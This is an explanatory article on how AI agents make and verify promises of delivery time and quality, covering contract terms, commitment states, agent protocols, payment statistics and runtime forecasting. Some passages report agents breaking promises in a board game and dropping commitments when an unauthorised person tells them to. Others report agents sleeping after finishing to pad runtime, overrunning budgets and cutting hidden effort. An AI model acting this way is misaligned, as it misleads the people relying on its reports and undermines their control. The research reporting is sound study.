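# Delivery Commitments Between AI Agents: Making and Checking Promises of Time and Quality

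## What a delivery commitment between AI agents is

A delivery commitment is a promise to deliver stated work, to a stated quality, by a stated time. Between AI agents, one agent makes the promise on behalf of the person or company that runs it, and another agent relies on it. The client orders and pays for the work, and the provider promises to deliver it. Each term covers both the agent and its owner. Research on these commitments draws on contract theory, the part of economics that deals with agreements between parties who know different things, and on older computer science research on dividing work among machines.

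A current AI agent is a large language model inside software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome. Nobody knows beforehand how many rounds a task will need, which is one reason an agent's runtime (the clock time it takes to finish) and cost are hard to promise.

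An agent hands over work by sending another agent a description of the task, with the files and permissions it requires, and waiting for a result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation is more than dividing a job into pieces, because it also passes on authority and responsibility, and somebody has to answer for the outcome. An agent with a task can do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, use an outside agent it has reason to trust, or try one it has never dealt with. These options differ in expected cost and confidence.

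Whether agents have conflicting interests depends largely on who owns them. A company that owns a whole pipeline sets every agent's objectives and can read the logs. It bears the same loss whichever agent produces a bad result, so no owner profits from the failure. Control can still fail without any conflict of interest. Ye and Tan, in *Agent Contracts*, describe a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill.

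When an agent delegates work to an agent with a different owner, it can no longer count on access to the logs or a common interest. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under one owner, trust depends on knowing where each agent came from. On a platform whose rules several organisations accept, the platform mediates trust, and the new risks come from divergent incentives and from counterparties whose inner workings outsiders cannot see. On the open internet, no authority vouches for either party, and an agent has no basis for trust unless it verifies what it receives.

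### An order with numbers

Suppose that at noon a client orders a cleaned, translated table of product records for $100, due at 18:00. The table is worth $160 to the client if it arrives on time, and $20 less for each hour it is late. The client gains $60 from on-time delivery. If it must pay the full price even for a late table, it breaks even when the table arrives at 21:00 and loses money after that.

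The provider hires two subcontractors, which are providers that work for another provider. An extraction agent pulls the records from their sources for $30, and a translation agent then translates them for $20. The provider spends another $20 merging the results, which leaves it $30 of the client's $100. These agents form a chain, a series in which each agent needs the output of the one before.

Careful extraction costs the extraction agent $18 and careless extraction costs $6, so on a flat fee of $30 it earns $12 by being careful and $24 by being careless. The client sees one table and one price, and may not know that an extraction agent exists.

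### Three reasons why a commitment fails

A commitment is credible if the provider can keep it and has reason to, and the client can tell this before relying on it. A provider breaches a commitment if it delivers late or fails to deliver what it promised, which can happen because it lacks either the ability or a reason to keep the commitment. A commitment can also fail when the provider keeps it but cannot prove that it did.

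A provider may break a commitment because it lacks the ability to keep it. It may have guessed that extraction takes two hours when it takes five, or the extraction agent's model may be too weak for badly formatted sources. The remedies are a better forecast of runtime and quality, a provider with a relevant record, a later deadline, or a spare subcontractor. Penalties help much less because no fine can make a provider able to finish by 18:00, although the prospect of one may stop it from making the promise.

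A provider may also be able to keep its commitment but earn more by breaking it. The extraction agent in the example earns $12 less if it takes care. The main provider might receive a better-paid order at 14:00 and put the table aside. Economists call the extraction agent's case moral hazard. The client cannot observe the care, computation or choice of model that goes into the work, so it cannot pay for them directly. Better forecasting does not solve this problem of hidden effort. The remedies are pay that depends on the result, deductions for lateness, a bond (the provider's own money, deposited in advance and forfeited on breach), and the prospect of losing future orders.

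This can all happen without a scheming program. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change when agents act for different people and organisations who don't know each other's objectives. An owner who quietly moves the extraction work to a cheaper model keeps the saving, while the model runs as configured. Ye and Tan point out that software typically creates a language-model agent for one task and then discards it, so there is no lasting agent to punish. A penalty therefore has to fall on the owner, or on money that the owner has put up.

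The remaining failure is that neither agent can prove whether the work meets the agreement. Suppose the provider delivers an accurate table at 17:50 and the client replies that a tenth of the records are wrong. Without an agreed way to settle the dispute, an honest provider may go unpaid, and a careless one may collect the full price from a client that cannot detect the errors. To prevent this, the two agents can agree on an acceptance test, which is a check that decides whether the work counts as done, and an evaluator, the party or program that applies it. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the client's payment until the work is accepted or refused, keeps the client from taking the table without paying. Somebody must still decide who is right, so escrow without a usable test mostly turns the dispute into one over whether to release the payment.

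A client can't easily tell these failures apart. A table that arrives at 20:00 looks the same whether the provider misjudged the work or preferred another customer, and a client that guesses wrong will choose the wrong remedy. If the provider forecasts poorly, heavier fines will probably lead it to pad its quotes and refuse work. Proof is especially important because pay and reputation can only depend on what somebody can check.

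### Which tasks are easy to hand over

How much trouble this causes depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task features that matter for delegation. Some describe the size of the job: its complexity, expected duration, cost, and the tools, data access or computing power it needs. Others describe its stakes and setting: how critical it is, how uncertain its inputs and chance of success are, what legal or operational limits apply, and how much sensitive background the provider must see. Another is subjectivity, or how far success is a matter of taste. A compelling logo needs rounds of human feedback, while a task with objective criteria suits a strict contract that the provider either meets or fails.

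Two features of a task matter most for delivery commitments. Verifiability is how difficult it is to check the result and how many resources that takes. A mathematical proof or a formally verified program is easy to verify because a machine can check it, so the client hardly needs to trust the provider. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so the client needs either a highly trusted provider or expensive human oversight. Reversibility is the degree to which a task's effects can be undone. A draft email can be discarded, but sending an email, executing a trade or deleting a database can't be undone. For irreversible tasks, Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on who bears liability and tighter control from above.

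The product table falls somewhere in between. The delivery time is easy to verify from a timestamp, and a script can count rows and catch empty fields. Checking whether each price matches its source takes more work, because the evaluator has to go back to the source, and the quality of a translation is partly a matter of judgement. So one order contains a promise about time that is easy to check and a promise about quality that is only partly checkable. An obvious option for a provider under pressure is to deliver on time but take less care with the work.

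How reversible a mistake is depends on how the client uses the table. A wrong table does little harm while it sits in a file, but if the client feeds it straight into a live shop, wrong prices reach customers before anyone checks them. The client can keep mistakes reversible by, for instance, holding the table back for an hour of checks. If it needs the table in use by 18:00, it then has to ask for it by 17:00.

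### From the Contract Net to today's protocols

Long before language models, *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how a network of processors could divide a large problem by awarding each other contracts. A node with a task announces it with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a closing time for bids. Idle nodes rank the announcements they have received and bid on one that suits them. The announcing node ranks the bids and awards the contract to the best bidder, or to the first that is good enough. The announcing node is then the manager of that contract, and the winner is the contractor. A contractor may split its task and announce the parts in turn, which makes it a manager as well and creates a chain of subcontracts.

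In Smith's simulation of a vehicle-tracking sensor network, node 25 announced a signal-collection task. Node 42 bid with its position and a list of three sensors, and the award specified which two to use.

A bid in this system commits a node to do the work, but not by any particular time. The only deadline in the announcement is the one for bidding. A node can win several awards at once and queues them in order of arrival, and Smith conceded that an urgent task might wait behind a less important one. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. The system has no payments or penalties and needs none, since all the nodes belong to one problem solver and have nothing to gain from a false bid. The protocol thus deals with inability by matching tasks to capable nodes and replacing those that break down, but it does not address incentives or proof.

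Today's protocols connect agents that may well belong to strangers, and each protocol does a different job. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its development kits. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which came from Google, carries messages between agents and reports the status of a task. The x402 protocol, which the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, builds a payment into a web request. The seller's server answers a request with a price, the buyer's software sends the request again with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary settles the payment on a blockchain.

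None of them makes a promise reliable. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, observe that MCP and A2A define how parties communicate but leave trust to whoever builds on top. A2A deliberately treats the other agent as a closed box. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, the client gets a task number, the states the task passes through, and a card that describes the agent. A task record holds identifiers, a state, a history and the output, but no due time or quality standard. One of the states is "completed", which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines as a task that has finished successfully. But the provider reports that state itself, and the extraction agent would report it whether its work was careful or careless.

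Payment has a similar gap. x402 can ensure that a seller is paid before it answers, but it gives the buyer no assurance about what the seller will send back. Faulty code can undermine even the seller's protection. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, reviewed problem reports from software projects in this field and found cases where a program delivered the work although the payment had failed, and one where a server refused a valid payment. Newer standards aim to fill these gaps. ERC-8004 is a public registry of agent identities and ratings, and ERC-8183, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes it, holds a client's payment until an evaluator rules on the work. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a review of the Agentverse marketplace, found that it had payments and star ratings but no way to enforce a service guarantee.

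### How much paid work there is

According to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of this traffic, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents.

Counts like this are weak evidence of demand, because a payment costs almost nothing to make and anyone can pay themselves. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. About 21% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round in a closed loop, and another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name, and at most $20.3 million could not be proven fake.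 The value of genuine payments could therefore lie anywhere between those two amounts.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis from the firm TRM Labs, examines $52.7 million in x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. About half remained after screening for self-payment and similar patterns, and between 0.6% and 7.5% of that remainder, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents rather than ordinary scripts. Hodge estimates the current flow at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the low end of that range. The test may undercount agents because it classifies a buyer that keeps paying the same price as a script, and many real agents might do that.

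Most of these payments buy a single call to a data source or a model, which returns an answer in seconds and leaves no promise to keep. Jobs that one agent does for another make up a smaller share. In late October 2026, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, an analytics firm's running tally, showed 413,569 such jobs on Base and $1.0 million settled between agents over all time. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average job paid about $2.40, and the $100 table would cost about forty times that. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, cites a higher figure from the designers of ERC-8183 of over $3 million on a single platform, without escrow or verification. Nobody has audited that figure, and it is inconsistent with ASPERN's.

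Public blockchains also don't record transactions that companies settle by ordinary invoice, and the only evidence on those transactions comes from interviews. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents, and those agents stay under one owner.

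## Writing terms for time and quality

A provider can hardly fail a request to "do this well and soon", because each party can read it as it likes. To make a breach recognisable, the client and the provider have to agree on facts that an outsider could check afterwards. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, list what one language-model agent should settle with another when it hands over work: the outcome, the condition that starts the work, the criterion for completion, the scope, the permissions, the resource budget and the timing. If the agents have different owners, the order should also state whether the provider may subcontract and when the order ends. With a few details added to the example, the order for the product table could look like this:

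| Term | In the order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1,000 product records with name, size, price and source link, translated into English | Row and column counts |
| Inputs from the client | Source links and a glossary by 12:30; the order lapses if they have not arrived by 14:00 | Upload time |
| Acceptance test | No empty fields; at least 98 of 100 sampled prices match their source; a named judge passes the translation | Test results |
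| Deadline | 18:00, or later by as much as the inputs were late | Submission time |
| Resource limits | At most 5,000 requests to the source sites | Request logs |
| Subcontracting | Extraction and translation only; the provider stays answerable for both | Names of the subcontractors |
| End of the order | 21:00, after which the client may refuse the table and owes nothing | The clock |

The order ends at 21:00, the client's break-even time. The resource limit covers only requests to the source sites, which might block an agent that sends too many. Under a fixed price, the provider pays for its own computation, so the client has little reason to cap it. A client that pays by usage needs that cap.

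### Starting and stopping the clock

A deadline of 18:00 is incomplete unless the terms specify what has to happen by then. If the deadline applies to submission, a table that arrives at 17:50 is on time even if the evaluator needs an hour to check it. If it applies to acceptance, the same table is 50 minutes late, and a slow client can put a punctual provider in breach. But if any submission counts, the provider can meet the deadline by sending a half-finished file at 17:59. One solution is to count the submission time only if that submission later passes the test, and to give the evaluator a time limit too, after which the table counts as accepted. Nguyen and colleagues also separate submission from acceptance. In their scheme, a submission only supplies evidence, and the commitment ends when the client has verified it. A weak first submission is not yet a breach, since the provider may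 still have time to repair it.

When a deadline is counted from the arrival of the client's inputs, the client bears the delay if they are late. *Tosca* (2017), a paper on tracking commitments through the messages agents exchange, describes a purchase in which the customer must pay within ten time units of the quote and the merchant must ship within five units of the payment. The deadline for the table also depends on when the client acts. If the inputs arrive at 13:30 instead of 12:30, the table is due at 19:00, and the client bears the $20 loss that it caused. Under a fixed deadline of 18:00, the provider would have to make up the lost hour. The provider still needs the cut-off at 14:00, because it may have other work for the evening.

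A client with a single order needs a hard deadline, but one that sends the same provider many orders can instead require a share of them to be on time, which suits agents whose runtime varies. The required share should be lower than the provider's expected on-time rate, to allow for chance. Suppose each order independently has a 95% chance of being on time. Over 20 orders, the provider will be late more than once about 26% of the time, and so miss a 95% target. It would miss a 90% target, which allows two late orders, only about 8% of the time. A share also lets the provider choose which orders to neglect, so the client probably wants a limit on how late any single order can be.

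### Deciding what is good enough

A plain test works for anything a program can decide, such as whether the table has 1,000 rows. A score threshold is better where the client can tolerate a few errors, as with the prices. The order must then specify how the evaluator draws the sample, and the provider must not learn beforehand which 100 rows it will contain. Translation quality needs a judge. If the judge is a language model, the parties should name the model, its version and its instructions. Otherwise, the client could look for a harsher judge after delivery.

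Combining several conditions into one verdict can let work pass even when it fails an essential condition. Ye and Tan treat a contract as fulfilled when Σ wᵢ·1[φᵢ] ≥ θ, where φᵢ is a condition, wᵢ is its weight, 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and θ is the pass mark. If completeness has a weight of 0.3, prices 0.4 and translation 0.3, and the pass mark is 0.7, a complete table with correct prices passes even if its translation is useless. Any condition the client cannot do without should be a separate requirement, outside the sum.

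### The life cycle of a commitment

Researchers on multi-agent systems have long treated a commitment as a record whose state changes as events occur. In *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019) write it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor promises the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent comes true. For the table, the debtor is the provider and the creditor is the client. The antecedent is "the inputs have arrived by 14:00", and the consequent is "a table that passes the test has arrived by 18:00". Both statements are false at noon, and each becomes permanently false if it hasn't come true by its deadline.

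When the provider accepts the order at noon, the commitment is conditional. It comes into force, or "detaches", when the inputs arrive at 12:30. The provider discharges it by delivering a good table at 17:50, and violates it if 18:00 passes without one. If the inputs never arrive, the commitment expires at 14:00 without a violation. If the provider cancels at 12:10, before it has the inputs, it only terminates the commitment, but if it has the inputs and cancels at 14:00 to take a better-paid order, it violates the commitment. The client can also terminate the commitment without a violation by releasing the provider any time before it ends.

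Under this scheme, the provider's promise to deliver does not bind the client to pay, so payment needs its own commitment. Violation is also a final state, but a table that arrives at 20:00 is still worth $120 to the client, so the order needs another term for late delivery. Telang and colleagues likewise keep penalties outside the commitment.

The names of the states are not standard, so agents with different software could misunderstand each other. Telang and colleagues use "expired" to mean that the condition for starting never came true, while Ye and Tan use it to mean that the agent ran out of time. A client that reads "expired" in another system's log could blame a provider for running out of time when the provider's inputs never came.

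Subcontracting adds another ambiguity. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, describes a seller who promises that, once the buyer pays, a shipper will be committed to delivering the goods. The seller keeps this promise when the shipper takes on the commitment, even if the goods never arrive. If the provider made that kind of promise about extraction, the client could hold only the extraction agent responsible for wrong prices. The order therefore states that the provider remains responsible for both subcontracted parts.

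Keeping track of these states seems to help language-model agents. Nguyen and colleagues gave teams of sixteen agents office-type tasks and divided the tools so that no agent could finish alone. With GPT-5.4, their full system scored 72.8 out of 100, compared with 56.6 without the commitment life cycle. A separate score for how well the agents noticed, reported and repaired failures fell from 82.8 to 47.8. The agents all shared one goal, so the experiment is evidence about confusion, not cheating.

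Agents also make mistakes about who may cancel a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) start from the rule that only the party owed the promise, or someone authorised by that party or by the operator's policy, can release it. They put six models into scripted company chats in which an assistant made a promise to one person and somebody later tried to cancel it. Without a written policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69% of runs after the right person had directly cancelled it. Two larger models made the opposite mistake and dropped the promise after a colleague with no authority told them to, Qwen3.8-27B in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. Some of this was forgetting or stalling, since they also dropped 31% and 17%, respectively, of promises that nobody had cancelled.

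A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a task largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person. Smaller models still carried out cancelled tasks under the policy, but having the agent keep a ledger of its commitments stopped this in four of the five models that Wei and colleagues tried it on. For gpt-6-luna, adding the ledger to the policy raised the share of fully correct responses from 49% to 83%. An order should therefore name who can release the provider, and the provider should keep a written record of its current commitments instead of relying on the conversation.

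### Agent Contracts and the budget rule

Ye and Tan's framework combines many of these terms in one record, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). I describes the inputs, and O describes the output, including its format and minimum quality. S lists the tools and skills the agent may use. R limits resources such as tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), web searches and money, and T gives a start time and a maximum duration. Φ contains the success criteria, and Ψ contains the events that end the contract regardless of success. The record has no field for price or compensation because its main purpose is to keep agents from using too many resources.

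An agent that delegates work must divide its budget. The conservation rule is Σⱼ cⱼ ≤ B for every resource, where cⱼ is what agent j consumes and B is the budget for the whole job. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for surprises and returning whatever an agent leaves unused to a common pool. In the example, the provider commits $50 of its $100 to subcontractors and $20 to merging, so it stays within the price. Elapsed time follows the same rule only when agents work one after another, as they do here. If the inputs arrive at 12:30 and 10% of the time is held in reserve, extraction, translation and merging share 297 of the 330 minutes. Agents working in parallel could each use all 297 minutes.

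Ye and Tan tested the framework in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a contract that limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, the agents used 3,461 tokens on average. Without the contract, they had no token limit and up to six rounds, and they used 34,606 on average. The success rate was 52.9% with the contract and 60.0% without it. This difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

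In another experiment, three agents researched and reported on 50 topics under a joint limit of 100,000 tokens. The total never broke the conservation rule, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against its own limit of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. This happened because the token count for a model call is available only after the call ends, so a monitor can only block later calls.

The remaining experiments tested time pressure and quality thresholds. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit solved 70%, while agents with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit solved 86%. The reasoning setting and the time limit changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to the longer deadline. An earlier version of Ye and Tan's paper reports the same results with limits of 8 and 30 seconds, so the puzzles are a poor guide to how much time to allow. In 24 crisis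 communication exercises, contracts with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds cut token use by 23% with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

These experiments are good evidence that limits contain runaway costs, but they don't show that limits get work delivered. An agent that the monitor halts at 18:00 still hasn't produced a table. The monitor also needs access to the running agent, which a client rarely has when the provider is another company.

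### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Agents that trade without a person drafting every order have to write workable terms themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, test this with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player has two green chips for the neutral corner squares, and the rest of one player's chips are red and the rest of the other's are blue. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one that fails scores nothing. Both players can finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, only one can on 40, and neither can on the other 20.

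Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep the promise. Six models, instructed to be selfish, played against copies of themselves and broke an average of 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Some games began with up to eight turns of negotiation over a binding contract, which took one of three forms. In a formal tile contract, a language model turned the agreement into a structured list of who pays for which square, both players confirmed it, and the game carried it out automatically. A points contract used the same procedure to divide the points for finishing. In a natural-language contract, a judge model instead reread the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

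| Contract | Joint score (share of maximum) | Games in which both finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% |
| Formal, tiles | 0.89 | 79% |
| Formal, points | 0.78 | 62% |
| Natural language, tiles | 0.75 | 57% |

The gap was wider on boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished in 79% of games with the formal tile contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the natural-language one. Players used both kinds of tile contract for about the same number of squares, around 2.6 per game, which usually left them just short of the goal. With a natural-language contract, they made only half as many additional deals as with a formal one. When they refused a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, against 74% with the formal version. They seem to have believed that the vague natural-language contract covered more than it did.

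Wyse and colleagues found 3 errors in the 1,155 moves that the judge approved, though checking approved moves can't reveal any that it wrongly refused. A more likely cause than judging errors is that players with a formal contract saw a summary of the terms and had to confirm it, while the others went straight from conversation to play. The experiment does not separate the effect of formal language from that of this confirmation step. A delivery order could easily include both if the provider restates the terms as a list and the client confirms the list before work starts.

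The formal tile contract also protected a reliable player from an unreliable one. GPT-4.1 scored 0 without a contract and 54 with one when it moved first against Qwen-3-30B on boards where each player needed the other. On boards where only one player needed help, the contract raised that player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the other's, so the other player had little reason to sign. These results come from models well behind the current ones, and most played each board only once. A program can also check every term in this game, but it can't check every term in a contract for a translation.

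### What the terms leave out

At 15:00 one of the source sites goes offline, and the order has no term for that. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, explain that such gaps are normal because parties often can't specify every relevant contingency, and may be unable to describe events in enough detail for a court to verify later which one occurred. The outage may be easy to prove, but it is much harder to establish whether a careful extraction agent could have found the same records elsewhere.

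Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect further reasons from economics and law why contracts have gaps. Drafters fail to think of an event, or decide that a term would cost more to write or enforce than it is worth. They may also leave a gap on purpose, planning to renegotiate or to let a third party fill it once more is known. Silence can also be strategic, as when a provider whose extraction agent struggles with scanned catalogues avoids mentioning them. Language models make long contracts cheap to draft, which should shrink some of these gaps, but they don't make hidden facts verifiable or a provider more candid. Theory offers limited help in predicting which gaps will remain. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* points out that most papers in this field invoke transaction costs without deriving the incompleteness from them.

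The parties could agree in advance on how to revise the terms, but Hart and Moore show that this has severe limits, because the parties can always scrap the old contract and negotiate a new one. Suppose the order fixes the price at $100 even after an outage. At 17:00 the provider could threaten to walk away unless it gets $130, and a client with no alternative might agree because the table is worth $160 to it.

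Default rules fill gaps in a contract without a new negotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. Nobody would expect delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, although neither exception is written in the contract. Law and custom supply these terms. In another of their examples, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its path, while a worker paid per box walks around it because she knows that breaking it would have consequences for her.

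A marketplace for agents could supply some default terms that apply unless an order states otherwise. It might extend the deadline by however long the inputs are late, treat an evaluator's silence for an hour as acceptance, and allow only the client to release the provider. Such defaults work well for time, but they are harder to write for quality because the right answer varies with the circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, and they consider it impossible to write all such norms down. If the order doesn't settle whether a brand name should be translated, a general default probably won't either, so the parties need to name someone who can decide.

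## Forecasting what an agent can deliver

Before the provider accepts the order for the product table, it needs to estimate how long the job will take and how likely the result is to pass the acceptance test. Current agents forecast both poorly, usually overestimating how long they need and how likely they are to succeed.

### Filling a set time and predicting a runtime

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well agents know and control their own runtime on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks included coding, computer use, web research and exam questions. The study compared Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both running in Codex.

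In one experiment, each prompt ended with an instruction to work on the task for a full stated time, from one minute to 60 hours. Every agent attempted each task at three requested times, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. A run was on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time. Astra was on time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable's runs were only 1.9 times longer, compared with 12.1 times for Astra's. The gap remained when the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a subset of the tasks, so it comes mostly from the models.

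In another experiment, each agent predicted how many minutes it would need for a task, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| Agent | On time when given a duration | Forecasts that were too long | Typical forecast error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 66% | 2.9× | 1.4× too long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 83% | 3.8× | 3× too long |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 63% | 2.6× | 1.3× too long |

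The typical error is the geometric mean of the factors by which forecasts are too high or too low. For example, a forecast of 10 minutes is off by a factor of two whether the run takes 5 minutes or 20. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median runtimes were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

Astra is therefore good at working for a set time but poor at predicting how long a task will take. An agent can fill a set time by checking a clock, but to forecast its runtime it has to know what work lies ahead. A provider that quotes a deadline needs to be able to make that forecast. Neither experiment tested deadlines, since "work for five hours" is a different instruction from "finish by 18:00".

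Among 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, 14 explicitly slept after appearing to finish, and another 74 spent the end re-checking earlier work. Re-checking may be useful, but sleeping only delays delivery. On nearly two thirds of tasks, the longest requested time produced the same score as the shortest, and the score rose on only about a quarter. A client should therefore ask for the table *by* a certain time, and shouldn't assume that a later deadline will improve the work.

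### Why agents misjudge time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested older models on much shorter tasks and found larger errors. Most of the 68 tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The estimates of two small open models did not correlate significantly with actual durations. In six longer tasks that required tools, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

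Garikaparthi's explanation is that models were trained on text about how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and the prompt doesn't show which machine is running the model. Newer models partly account for being faster than people. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5's time estimates were about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer.

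A provider could still schedule work sensibly if its agent could predict which of two jobs would take longer. The models Garikaparthi tested predicted this almost perfectly for random pairs of tasks, but scored only 46–58% on 26 pairs designed to defeat simple rules of thumb. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 pairs right when the task labeled harder finished sooner. This shows that it relied on apparent difficulty, but the errors may matter little in practice, because many of the 26 pairs had nearly equal durations, such as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

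Agents make the opposite error when they estimate how much of a budget they still need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models in four settings. They then replayed each run and, at every turn, asked the same model to estimate a range for how much more of the budget it would use. The model could also declare the task impossible. The budget was tokens in three settings, and money, weeks and storage space in the fourth, a warehouse simulation. In every setting, every model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it. On coding tasks, the range contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44% of the time, depending on the model.

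Perhaps models overstate minutes because they have learned how long tasks take people, and have no similar reference for tokens. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether this is the reason. Whatever the reason, a provider that finishes early may still exceed its budget, and under a fixed price it pays for the overrun.

The models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run the first time the model rated the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A provider could use the same signal to warn its client during the afternoon instead of at 18:00.

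Agents can also lose track of time during a job. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes, on a simulated clock that advanced with every word. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message also stated the seconds remaining. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was on the number of turns instead of time, so they were able to negotiate.

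Other ways of conveying the time had mixed effects. A repeated reminder to act with urgency worked better than the countdown. An instruction to keep track of time raised the share of deals from 2% to 36% for the same GPT-5.1 model, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with it. Unlike the agents in AgentTime, these agents had no clock to check. A provider should give its agent the time remaining and test which form of reminder works for its model.

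### Quoting a deadline from past runs

A provider that has logged enough comparable jobs can quote a delivery time from its log instead of asking the agent. Suppose it has timed 99 earlier tables of about the same size, from when the inputs arrived to when a submission passed. Half of them took at most 200 minutes, 83 took at most 270, 95 took at most 310, and the slowest took nine hours. If the new job resembles the old ones, its runtime is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of taking no more than 310 minutes.

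The inputs arrive at 12:30, so the provider can promise the table for 17:40 with 95% confidence and accept the 18:00 deadline. If it quoted the median, it would promise 15:50 and be late half the time. If the client wants the table at 17:00, to leave an hour for checks, the chance of being on time falls to 83%. The client can then decide whether the hour for checks is worth the higher risk of late delivery.

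The provider quotes the k-th shortest runtime in its log of n jobs, where k is p(n + 1) rounded up and p is the promised probability of finishing on time. It needs at least 19 jobs for a 95% promise, and with exactly 19 it has to quote the longest runtime.

The log is useful only to the extent that its jobs resemble the next one. A new model, a busier server or messier sources can make old runtimes useless. The provider also has to keep failed jobs in the log. If another 11 tables never passed the test, only 95 of 110 jobs, or 86%, succeeded within 310 minutes. The provider should also time the whole job, because the 95th percentiles of separate stages don't simply add up to the 95th percentile of the total.

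The provider can log the ratio of actual runtime to the agent's forecast for jobs of different sizes, then multiply each new forecast by the 95th percentile of those ratios. This corrects forecasts that are consistently too long, but the provider still has to add a large margin if the forecasts are erratic.

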